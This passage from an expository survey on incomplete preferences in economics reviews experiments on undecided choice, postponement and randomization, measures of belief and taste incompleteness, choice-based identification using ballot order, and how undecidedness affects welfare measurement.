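Using both prices would distinguish the woman in the first row from people who like chance and people who are indifferent, but not from the person Kreps's model describes, whose tastes may change. Someone who expects to stay undecided would also look the same as someone who is indifferent.

### Answers that complete preferences rule out

Halevy and colleagues avoid changes of taste by asking all their questions about a pair of options on one screen. Each of their 218 participants went through 12 rounds, betting for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars on which of two shapes was larger. They answered three questions in each round.

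In two of the questions, participants compared a bet with a lottery that had a known chance of winning the same prize. For the bet on the left shape, a participant set a lower and an upper mark between 0 and 100 percent, and could put both in the same place. If the computer drew this question, it also drew the lottery's chance of winning at random. If that chance was below her lower mark, she got the bet. If it was above her upper mark, she got the lottery. If it was between the marks, she got one or the other with equal probability. She did the same for the bet on the right shape. In the third question, she chose one of the two bets or any mixture of them.

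A person who thinks the left shape has a 60 percent chance of being larger would set both marks at 60 for the left bet and at 40 for the right one, and bet on the left. But Halevy and colleagues wanted limits that also apply to people with more unusual preferences. Their broadest class covers everyone whose preferences are complete and convex and satisfy a weak form of transitivity. Convexity means that if two options are each at least as good as a third, so is any mixture of the two. The class includes people who follow the worst-case rule and most others who dislike unknown odds.

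Suppose a participant sets her marks at 45 and 55 percent for each bet and chooses an even mixture of the two bets in the third question. The following steps show that no one in this class could answer this way.

1. Her upper mark for the left bet means that she accepts a coin flip between that bet and a 55 percent chance, when she could have had the 55 percent chance for certain.
2. She does the same with the right bet.
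3. By convexity, an even mixture of these two coin flips must also be at least as good to her as a 55 percent chance.
4. The mixture gives her each bet with probability one quarter and the 55 percent chance with probability one half. Exactly one of the bets must win, so the two bets together amount to a 50 percent chance.
5. Her overall chance of winning is therefore ½ × 50 + ½ × 55 = 52.5 percent.

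If her preferences were complete, she would have to like a 52.5 percent chance of a prize at least as much as a 55 percent chance of the same prize, which is a contradiction. If her preferences are incomplete, the contradiction doesn't arise. Someone whose estimates run from 45 to 55 percent can't rank either bet against any chance in that range, and may flip a coin whenever she can't rank her options.

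Answers to the third question can also break the limits. Suppose someone bets on the right shape for certain, but puts her lower mark for that bet at 45 percent. By choosing the right bet alone, she turns down a mixture of three parts right and one part left. That mixture is the same as a coin flip between the right bet and a 50 percent chance. Yet her marks mean she accepts a coin flip between the right bet and a 49 percent chance, which is worse than the mixture she turned down.

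In 53 percent of rounds, people answered as ordinary expected utility theory predicts, with a single probability for each shape. In 41 percent, they set a range for at least one bet, and the ranges averaged about 27 percentage points wide. Among the rounds with a range, 43 percent fell outside the limits for convex preferences. A narrower class, which includes most of the best-known models with several probability estimates, failed to explain 90 percent of the rounds with a range. Overall, 73 percent of participants broke the limits for convex preferences at least once, 42 percent in at least three rounds and 19 percent in at least five.

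The contradiction in the numbered steps is rarer than these figures suggest. In 82 percent of the rounds with a range, the marks alone were compatible with convex preferences. Most of the violations came from marks that did not fit the answer to the third question. An undecided person might well flip a coin in one question and just pick a bet in another, but someone with complete preferences could also break that limit by moving a slider a little too far.

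Halevy and colleagues call their count a lower bound because people with incomplete preferences can also give answers within the limits. This holds only if few of the violations were slips. People took longer over the rounds in which they broke the limits (a median of 39.6 seconds against 34.6), which suggests they weren't rushing. But among people who got three easy rounds right, with those rounds excluded, the share with at least five violations falls from 19 to 8 percent. The share with at least one falls proportionally less, from 73 to 62 percent.

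The difference between two of the rounds is harder to explain by carelessness. One round showed two squares and the other showed two rectangles with almost the same areas. People were about equally good at identifying the larger shape (58 and 55 percent). With the squares, half of the people set both bets at exactly 50 percent, as an indifferent person would, and 32 percent gave a range. With the rectangles, only 18 percent set both at 50 and 54 percent gave a range. Violations of the broader limits rose from 19 to 28 percent. Judging a rectangle's area requires weighing its height against its width, so the result resembles what Deparis and colleagues found when people weighed the rent of flats against their distance from work.

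The Californian lists and the Toronto shapes both rely on coin flips, but a taste for chance doesn't explain all the results. The Toronto participants chose a mixture of the two bets in 63 percent of rounds. Indifference could explain 32 percent of these mixtures, and convex preferences another 38 percent. The other 30 percent fitted neither explanation.

### Why the percentages differ

The table shows these results next to those from the experiments on stated incomparability and postponement. The costs apply only if the computer draws the decision for payment.

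| Experiment and answer | Options | Share of people | Share of choices | Cost | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubitt and colleagues: "not sure" | lottery or sure sum | 87% for an average lottery | 25–27% of the gap between prizes, in one series | none | pleasing the experimenter |
| Nielsen and Rigotti: "I don't know" | gambles on an event | 39% at least once in 50 | under 3% | no direct cost | inattention |
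| Danan and Ziegelmeyer: postponing | lottery or sure sum | two-thirds of those who fitted the theory | average measure of 17% | a small bonus | uncertain future tastes |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues: postponing | headsets | 35% at least once in 26 | about 17% | £0.50 or £1 | saving effort |
| Gerasimou: postponing | gift cards | 51% at least once in 50 | about 7% | £0.30 | close calls |
| Cettolin and Riedl: fair draw | known or unknown urn | 48% more than once in 21 | 10% | none | taste for chance |
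| Cettolin and Riedl: fair draw | lottery or sure sum | 10% more than once in 21 | – | none | taste for chance |
| Agranov and Ortoleva: mixing | lotteries and sure sums | 64–74% for each list | 32–41% | none | taste for chance |
| Ong and Qiu: mixing | accept or reject an offer | 86.5% more than once in 11 | about 45% | none at first | partial punishment |
| Halevy and colleagues: answers outside the limits | bets on shapes | 73% at least once in 12 | 21% | none | slips |

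The share of people who give answers counted as signs of incomplete preferences ranges from 10 to 87 percent, and both extremes come from choices between a lottery and a sure sum. They can't both be the share of people with incomplete preferences. Each depends on which answers the experimenter counts, how many chances people have to give them, and which options people see.

The woman in the earlier example, who can't rank a lottery paying €0 or €20 against any sure sum between €5 and €10, can get different results from different tests even though her preferences stay the same. If she fills in a list of sure sums that rises in steps of 50 cents, she will be unsure in about ten rows, and Cubitt and colleagues would count her. If an experimenter instead offers her 50 choices between the lottery and sums below €4 or above €12, she will never say "I don't know" and will seem to have complete preferences.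 If the only alternative to choosing is a box that says she is indifferent, she may leave it blank.

The number of chances people have to say "I don't know" or postpone also matters. Someone who says "I don't know" once in 50 comparisons and someone who postpones nearly every menu each count as one person.

The widths of people's ranges are easier to compare. If we count the Californians without a range as having a width of zero, the average width for the $20 lottery is about 24 percent of the gap between the prizes. That is close to the 25 to 27 percent that Cubitt and colleagues found in one series of lotteries, even though one experiment used unpaid statements of doubt and the other used paid coin tosses. The two experiments used different lotteries, so the agreement may be partly luck.

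### Two methods on the same people

A better way to compare two methods is to use both on the same people. Arts, Ong and Qiu (2024) did this with random choice and stated confidence in *Measuring decision confidence*. Participants compared a lottery with various sure payments and chose the probability of getting each option. They separately reported how confident they were in choosing one over the other. For the typical participant, the correlation between these probabilities and the reported confidence was 0.86 to 0.89.

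A high correlation is not very surprising. When the sure payment is very low, almost everyone will be confident in the lottery and choose it outright, and when the payment is very high, almost everyone will be confident in the payment and choose that. Both answers therefore move in the same direction as the payment rises, even for someone who chooses the odds for reasons unrelated to doubt. Arts and colleagues also found that the two answers agreed in level, which is more telling. People who gave an option a 70 percent chance tended to be about 70 percent confident in it.

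The Toronto experiment also collected two kinds of answer from each person. People mixed the two bets in 91 percent of the rounds where they had set a range, compared with about 44 percent of the other rounds. But setting a range and mixing the bets both involve coin flips, so a liking for chance could also explain this link.

None of the experiments in the table offered the same people both an "I don't know" answer and a chance to postpone for a fee, so we don't know whether people who say they can't rank two options are the ones who would pay to wait. An experimenter could find out by giving the same people the same pairs in both forms, some days apart, and also offering a coin toss for the same fee. If people said "I don't know" about a pair, paid to postpone it and refused to pay for the toss, their choices would be hard to explain by a taste for chance. People who paid to postpone pairs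 they had ranked without hesitation would more likely be saving effort or allowing for a change of taste.

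## What the results imply for models of preference

An economist can accept that people sometimes cannot rank two options and still model them as if they always could. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes this position, which assumes complete preferences and treats occasional departures from the model as random fluctuations in what people express. Some fluctuation certainly exists. The psychologist Amos Tversky wrote in 1969 that people often choose differently when they face the same pair several times. If such fluctuations explained all the experimental results, there would be little reason to give up completeness.

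### Noise, learning and effort

A person with complete preferences could appear to have incomplete ones for three reasons. She may know her ranking but make random mistakes, she may still be learning what she likes, or working out her ranking may take more effort than the choice is worth.

| Account | "I don't know" | Paying to postpone | Reversals | Repeated choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete preferences | when each option has a large advantage | if she expects to make up her mind | on pairs she can't rank | doubts last unless she resolves them |
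| Random mistakes | when options are close in value | little reason to | when options are close in value | reversals stay as common |
| Learning | mostly at first | mostly at first | mostly early, and later choices last | doubts and reversals fade |
| Effort | when comparing is laborious | when the effort costs more than the fee | where she guesses | doubts last if she never does the work |

Deparis and colleagues found that people comparing flats reported more doubt when each flat had a large advantage over the other. Random mistakes alone do not explain this. An economist could add the assumption that people make more mistakes when the trade-off is large, but the mistake account would then predict reversals on the same pairs as incompleteness does. Reversals could then no longer be used to tell the two accounts apart, as Nielsen and Rigotti concede about their own data.

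The best evidence on learning comes from Dohmen and Gerasimou's (2025) *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, a newer version of their study in which people faced the same 15 menus of lotteries five times without feedback. The share of participants whose choices fitted a single ranking without ties rose from 34 percent in the first round to 57.5 percent in the last. The average time per decision fell from 20.7 to 8.1 seconds.

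At the end of the experiment, the researchers returned to pairs from which a participant had chosen one lottery in the first round and the other in the last. They asked which one she preferred now, without telling her which choice had come first, and she could answer "I don't know". In 494 such cases, people named their later choice 71 percent of the time and their earlier choice 25.5 percent, and said they didn't know in 3.5 percent. If the reversals had been random slips around a fixed ranking, people should have named the two choices about equally often. If people had been unable to rank the lotteries, more of them should have said they didn't know. The answers best fit the explanation that people learned what they preferred as they went along, although they had no money at stake in this question and may have just remembered their latest choice.

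Learning and incompleteness can overlap, however. A person's preferences are incomplete until she has formed a ranking of her options. Sen's tentative incompleteness would produce the same improvement over the five rounds.

Postponement did not fade as learning would predict. More tellingly, the people who postponed became much more consistent in their other choices. In the first round, 50 people postponed at least once, and the other choices fitted a single ranking for 15 of them. In the last round, this was true for 34 of the 46 people who postponed. These 46 people postponed on only about two menus each, so their consistency doesn't come from having made very few choices. Most of them postponed on a menu or two and chose consistently from the rest, as incomplete preferences predict.

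A wish to save effort could also explain why people postponed, since postponing cost less than a penny per menu on average. In the first round, people took about as long to postpone as to choose. By the last, they took 5.6 seconds to postpone and 8.2 to choose, apparently because they already knew which menus they wanted to skip. Mathematics students postponed less than humanities students, as we would expect if people were avoiding arithmetic. But none of the four cognitive test scores that Dohmen and Gerasimou collected significantly predicted who would postpone. Effort probably explains most of the 192 postponements on the pair with awkward probabilities, but it is a less obvious explanation for the 59 on the simpler version of that pair. Since people also postponed 13 and 19 times on two pairs in which one lottery was plainly better, perhaps 40 of those 59 postponements, out of 1,540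 decisions, might reflect incomparability.

Ties explain some of the remaining inconsistency. Dohmen and Gerasimou combined each person's five answers to a menu, treating lotteries the person had chosen at different times as equally good. Only 34 people fitted a single ranking without ties in all 75 decisions, but allowing ties added another 46. This method could misclassify incomparability as indifference, since someone who can't rank two lotteries may also alternate between them. It also counts a postponement only if the person postponed that menu all five times. Still, the ties must form a transitive ranking, which haphazard choices would rarely do.

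Noise could also explain many of the same people's choices. In random utility models, a person draws a new ranking from a fixed set of possibilities each time she chooses. Of the 68 people who passed the study's two main tests of these models, 65 also fitted a fixed ranking with ties. The data therefore don't show whether much of the later variation comes from noise or indifference, though they do support learning as the main cause of early inconsistency. The best evidence for incompleteness is the small, stable number of postponements, but effort might also explain these.

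### Separating tastes from choices

If some preferences are incomplete, a model still needs a rule for what people do when they must choose. One approach uses two relations. The first, ≻, represents only the person's tastes and may be incomplete. The second records what she takes from each pair, and is complete because she always takes something. The two must agree whenever her tastes rank a pair, so if x ≻ y, she takes x.

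The second relation can contain a cycle even when the first is transitive. For example, let gamble A⁺ be gamble A with $0.50 added to both payoffs. The woman whose estimates of the chance of a verb run from 0.3 to 0.5 prefers A⁺ to A, but cannot rank either against B. When she has to choose, she might settle on whichever estimate comes to mind.

| Pair | Her tastes | Estimate she uses | Values | She takes |
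|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | no ranking | 0.5 | $10.00 and $8.00 | A |
| B and A⁺ | no ranking | 0.3 | $10.40 and $10.10 | B |
| A⁺ and A | A⁺ ≻ A | any | A⁺ worth $0.50 more | A⁺ |

She chooses A over B, B over A⁺, and A⁺ over A, which is a cycle. But she has a strict preference in only one pair of the three gambles, so her preferences cannot be intransitive.

Each choice is also the best one under some estimate that she takes seriously. Theorists call a preference justifiable if at least one such estimate supports it, whereas Bewley's rule requires every estimate to support it. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) places both rules in a larger class. Bewley's rule always satisfies transitivity and justifiable preferences always satisfy completeness, but other members of the class can violate both axioms. In 2016, Nishimura and Ok developed a general theory that assumes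 neither axiom.

If the woman starts with A⁺ and accepts a swap for B and then a swap for A, the cycle leaves her $0.50 poorer. She can avoid this by keeping what she has when in doubt, as Bewley assumes, or by remembering that she gave up A⁺. In *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler argues that being unable to rank options does not make a person irrational. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) notes that his earlier work pointed out that forced choices can cycle even when the underlying tastes are transitive. It also observes that an economist could instead describe the cycle with a complete but intransitive preference. Forced choices alone give no reason to favor one description over the other. If people can decline to choose, the two-relation model predicts fewer cycles. The headset experiments support this prediction better than the lottery experiment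 in Alicante does.

How often cycles appear depends on how people choose when they have no preference. Danan contrasts selecting an option with randomizing. A woman who always selects using an estimate of 0.4 will never produce a cycle. If she instead tosses a fair coin for each pair she can't rank, she will choose A over B and B over A⁺, and so produce a cycle, only one time in four. Even a person who chooses at random will look consistent on most triples like this one, so a low rate of cycles is weak evidence that preferences are complete.

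If people keep what they have when they can't rank the options, that could explain some well-known departures from standard theory. Suppose a man can't rank a mug against any sum from $3 to $6. If he keeps what he has when in doubt, he will pay at most $3 for the mug, but once he owns it, he won't sell it for less than $6. Psychologists call this gap the endowment effect. *Choices without preferences* (2025) develops a rational analysis of choice under incomplete preferences and applies it to this effect, to people's attachment to the status quo and to their reluctance to abandon sunk costs. Other factors, such as a dislike of losses, could also explain the gap, so the gap alone does not show that his preferences are incomplete.

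An economist may still want a complete ranking because it is useful for predicting choices. In *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, Nishimura and Ok (2023) look for the complete preference whose choices differ least, in total, from those of a person's incomplete preference. They prove that the best approximation keeps the person's existing rankings and fills in the rest. The added rankings are not the person's own preferences.

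### How incomplete preferences are

The experiments mostly count people or answers, and both depend on which options the experimenter offers. Karni and Vierø instead measure the range of alternatives that a person can't rank against a given bet or lottery. They define three widths:

- Belief incompleteness is the range of known chances of winning that she can't rank against a bet with the same prizes.
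- Taste incompleteness is the range of sure sums that she can't rank against a lottery with known odds.
- Overall incompleteness is the range of sure sums that she can't rank against a bet with unknown odds.

Using the same prizes isolates beliefs, because a person who compares two chances of winning €20 does not need to know how much risk she can bear. Karni and Vierø prove that in the model of Galaabaatar and Karni, where both tastes and beliefs can be imprecise, the first measure equals the width of the person's range of probabilities and does not depend on her utility functions or the prizes.

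Suppose a woman thinks an event has a 40 to 60 percent chance of happening, and is drawn to both linear and square-root utility. For a bet that pays €20 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise, her belief incompleteness is 20 percentage points. Her taste incompleteness is €5, because she values the earlier lottery, which has the same prizes and even odds, at anywhere from €5 to €10. She values the bet at anywhere from €3.20 (a 40 percent chance with square-root utility) to €12 (a 60 percent chance with linear utility), so her overall incompleteness is €8.80. Under linear utility alone, her range of beliefs would produce a width of €4. Adding the €5 for tastes gives €9 instead of €8.80, because her tastes produce a width of €5 at even odds but only €4.80 at a 40 percent chance.

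When the two prizes are close together, tastes hardly affect her overall incompleteness. If the bet pays €10.20 or €10, her incompleteness is about 4 cents. That is a fifth of the 20-cent gap between the prizes, which almost exactly matches the 20-point range of her beliefs. An experimenter could therefore use a small gap to isolate beliefs, but participants would have little reason to answer carefully.

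Existing experiments could supply rough estimates. Danan and Ziegelmeyer's average of 17 percent is the taste measure divided by the gap between the lottery's prizes, as Karni and Vierø explain. The Nottingham unsure ranges provide the same measure in pounds. For beliefs, Cettolin and Riedl compared an unknown urn with known chances in steps of five points. People used the draw for 2.1 questions on average, or a range of about 10 points. In Toronto, participants marked the two ends of the range themselves. If we count rounds without a range as zero, the average there was at most about 11 points. These estimates assume that people used draws and coin flips because they could not rank the options, not because they liked randomizing.

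The measures also reveal a problem for imprecise tastes. For small lotteries with known odds, Karni and Vierø derive the approximation

taste incompleteness ≈ ½ · σ² · (r_max − r_min)

Here σ² is the variance of the lottery's payoff, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest Arrow-Pratt coefficients of risk aversion (−u″/u′) among the person's utility functions. Variance rises with the square of the gap between the prizes, so if the gap becomes six times as wide, the range of doubtful sums should become about 36 times as wide.

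In one Nottingham series, the gap between the prizes grew from £4 to £24 while the odds and the expected value stayed the same. A person undecided between linear and square-root utility would have a range of about £0.06 for the first lottery and £2.20 for the last. The actual ranges averaged £1.00 and £6.55, so they grew roughly in proportion to the gap. Imprecise beliefs would produce this pattern, but these participants knew the odds. Perhaps people are unsure how much weight to give even a known probability. Or, as before, they may have marked about a quarter of every list out of habit. In either case, a set of smooth utility functions does not explain the pattern, which weakens Nielsen and Rigotti's inference that doubts under known odds must come from tastes.

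Karni and Vierø also show how incompleteness affects investment. Suppose one asset pays €1 if a first event occurs, another pays €1 if a second event occurs, and an investor who dislikes risk starts with equal amounts of both. If she is sure that the events are equally likely, she will keep equal amounts only when the assets cost the same. If her estimate for the first event runs from 40 to 60 percent, she finds equal amounts acceptable whenever the first asset costs between 0.67 and 1.5 times as much as the second. A range of other portfolios is also acceptable to her, which makes her choice harder to predict. Greater incompleteness widens the range of acceptable portfolios and makes her less likely to respond to a change in prices.

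Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule also leads an investor with these estimates to hold equal amounts over the same range of prices, even though her preferences are complete. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by starting people with different unequal portfolios. Investors who follow the worst-case rule would move to the same best portfolio wherever they started, whereas investors with incomplete preferences and inertia would often keep the portfolio they started with.

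### Tests based on choices alone

In some data, people neither state doubts nor have a chance to postpone their choices. Ribeiro and Cajueiro ask whether such choices could come from a person who picks only options that nothing else on the menu beats. With complete preferences, a choice of x from {x, y, z} shows that x is at least as good as both y and z, so the researcher can simply check these comparisons for contradictions. With incomplete preferences, rejecting y shows only that x or z beats it. If a person rejects 20 options, and any of three others might have beaten each one, the researcher has more than three billion combinations to consider. Besides this computational difficulty, Ribeiro and Cajueiro show that a conclusive test may even require infinitely many observations.

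Another difficulty arises when the researcher sees only one pick from each menu. The person might have been just as willing to pick something else, so they didn't necessarily reject the options they left. A ranking that compares no options would then be consistent with every possible choice. Ribeiro and Cajueiro provide tools for cases where the researcher sees only some of the options a person would pick, and use them to compare complete and incomplete preferences in three existing experiments. Such a comparison has to account for the greater flexibility of incomplete preferences, because otherwise they will always fit at least as well as complete ones.

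Researchers can learn something about incomplete preferences even from the total choices of a whole population. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2021) gives each option an upper and a lower utility. A person prefers x to y only if the lower utility of x exceeds the upper utility of y. If the two intervals overlap, she can't rank the options and may choose either. The model makes no assumption about which one she chooses.

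Suppose 52 percent of voters choose candidate X and 48 percent choose Y. Everyone who prefers X votes for X, but some undecided voters may too. The share who prefer X could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 52 percent, and the share who prefer Y anywhere from 0 to 48 percent. The share who are undecided could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

Beresteanu and Rigotti narrow the possibilities by looking for something that changes votes without changing preferences, such as the order of names on the ballot. Suppose X receives 52 percent when her name comes first and 48 percent when it comes second, in otherwise similar places. At most 48 percent of voters can prefer X, because anyone who did would vote for her in either position. By the same reasoning, at most 48 percent can prefer Y. At least 4 percent must therefore be unable to rank the two.

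Beresteanu and Rigotti applied the method to two 2018 Ohio Supreme Court races, using precinct results from Lorain County. The order of names varied by precinct, and the ballot did not show the candidates' parties. They found that the order had a noticeable but small effect on the bounds. More than 20 percent of people who went to the polls did not vote in these races, which Beresteanu and Rigotti describe as one way incompleteness may appear.

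The method does not require people to report doubt, but it requires everyone with a preference to vote for the candidate they prefer. A voter in a hurry might tick the first name even though she would prefer the second after a moment's thought. Beresteanu and Rigotti also follow the usual practice of treating exact indifference as too rare to matter. That is reasonable for prices and lotteries, but a voter who has heard of neither judge may well be indifferent between them. Because voters pay nothing to leave the race blank, blank votes cannot distinguish indifference from incomparability, whereas a fee for postponing can.

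The model implies that a policy can make an option better and still reduce the share of people who choose it. This cannot happen if preferences are complete. But if some people are undecided, a modest improvement leaves them undecided, and they may happen to choose differently the second time. A campaign can therefore lose votes without making its candidate less attractive.

### Whether to count choices made without a preference

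Economists usually judge whether people are better off by what they would choose. This is questionable when a person says she couldn't rank the options and chose only because she had to. If economists treat her choice as a preference, they could use an arbitrary pick to justify a policy. But if they discard her choice whenever she says "I don't know", they trust that answer more than the experiments support, since some people gave it when one option was plainly better.

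It is therefore worth checking first whether more time would help. Dohmen and Gerasimou recommend relying on people's later choices, because repetition removes many mistakes. This makes sense for someone who was still learning, but if someone can't rank the options after seeing them five times, forcing her to choose in the last round would not give her a ranking. An analyst can reasonably decline to infer a preference from that choice, but may still have to decide whom to help.

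Burone and Decancq show how much can depend on whether preferences are treated as complete. They measure a person's well-being by her equivalent income, the income that would make a life with perfect health and social relations as good to her as her actual life. This is a single figure if her preferences are complete, but a range if they are incomplete. The range runs from the highest income at which she is sure such a life would be worse than her actual one to the lowest at which she is sure it would be better.

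To rank people with different ranges, an analyst has to turn each range into a number. Burone and Decancq prove that under four axioms the number must be

well-being = (1 − α) × lower end + α × upper end

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. One axiom comes close to assuming the formula, because it says that gains at one end offset losses at the other at a constant rate. Burone and Decancq acknowledge that this is a restriction and defend it as the simplest way to make the analyst's value judgment visible. Nothing in the axioms determines α.

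Suppose Anna's equivalent income lies between €1,500 and €1,700 a month, and Ben's between €1,000 and €2,600.

| Weight on the upper end (α) | Anna | Ben | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €1,500 | €1,000 | Ben |
| 0.5 | €1,600 | €1,800 | Anna |
| 1 | €1,700 | €2,600 | Anna |

The ranking changes when α is about 0.36. Using the lower end puts Ben ahead of Anna only because he is less sure how to compare his life with the alternatives, though it may seem cautious because it protects him in case he is badly off.

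The same thing happened in their Dutch survey. When Burone and Decancq used the lower end of each range, two-thirds of the people in the worst-off tenth had answered "Don't know" at some point. These people tended to have higher incomes, and counted as badly off mainly because their ranges were wide. Only 42 percent of this tenth remained in it when Burone and Decancq used the upper end. The choice of α also changed the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, by up to five points on a 100-point scale, with the lower ends giving higher inequality.

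An analyst can avoid choosing α by ranking one person above another only if both ends of the first person's range are higher than the other's. This takes people's doubts into account, but it leaves Anna and Ben unranked. A program that can afford to help only one of them will still need another way to choose.
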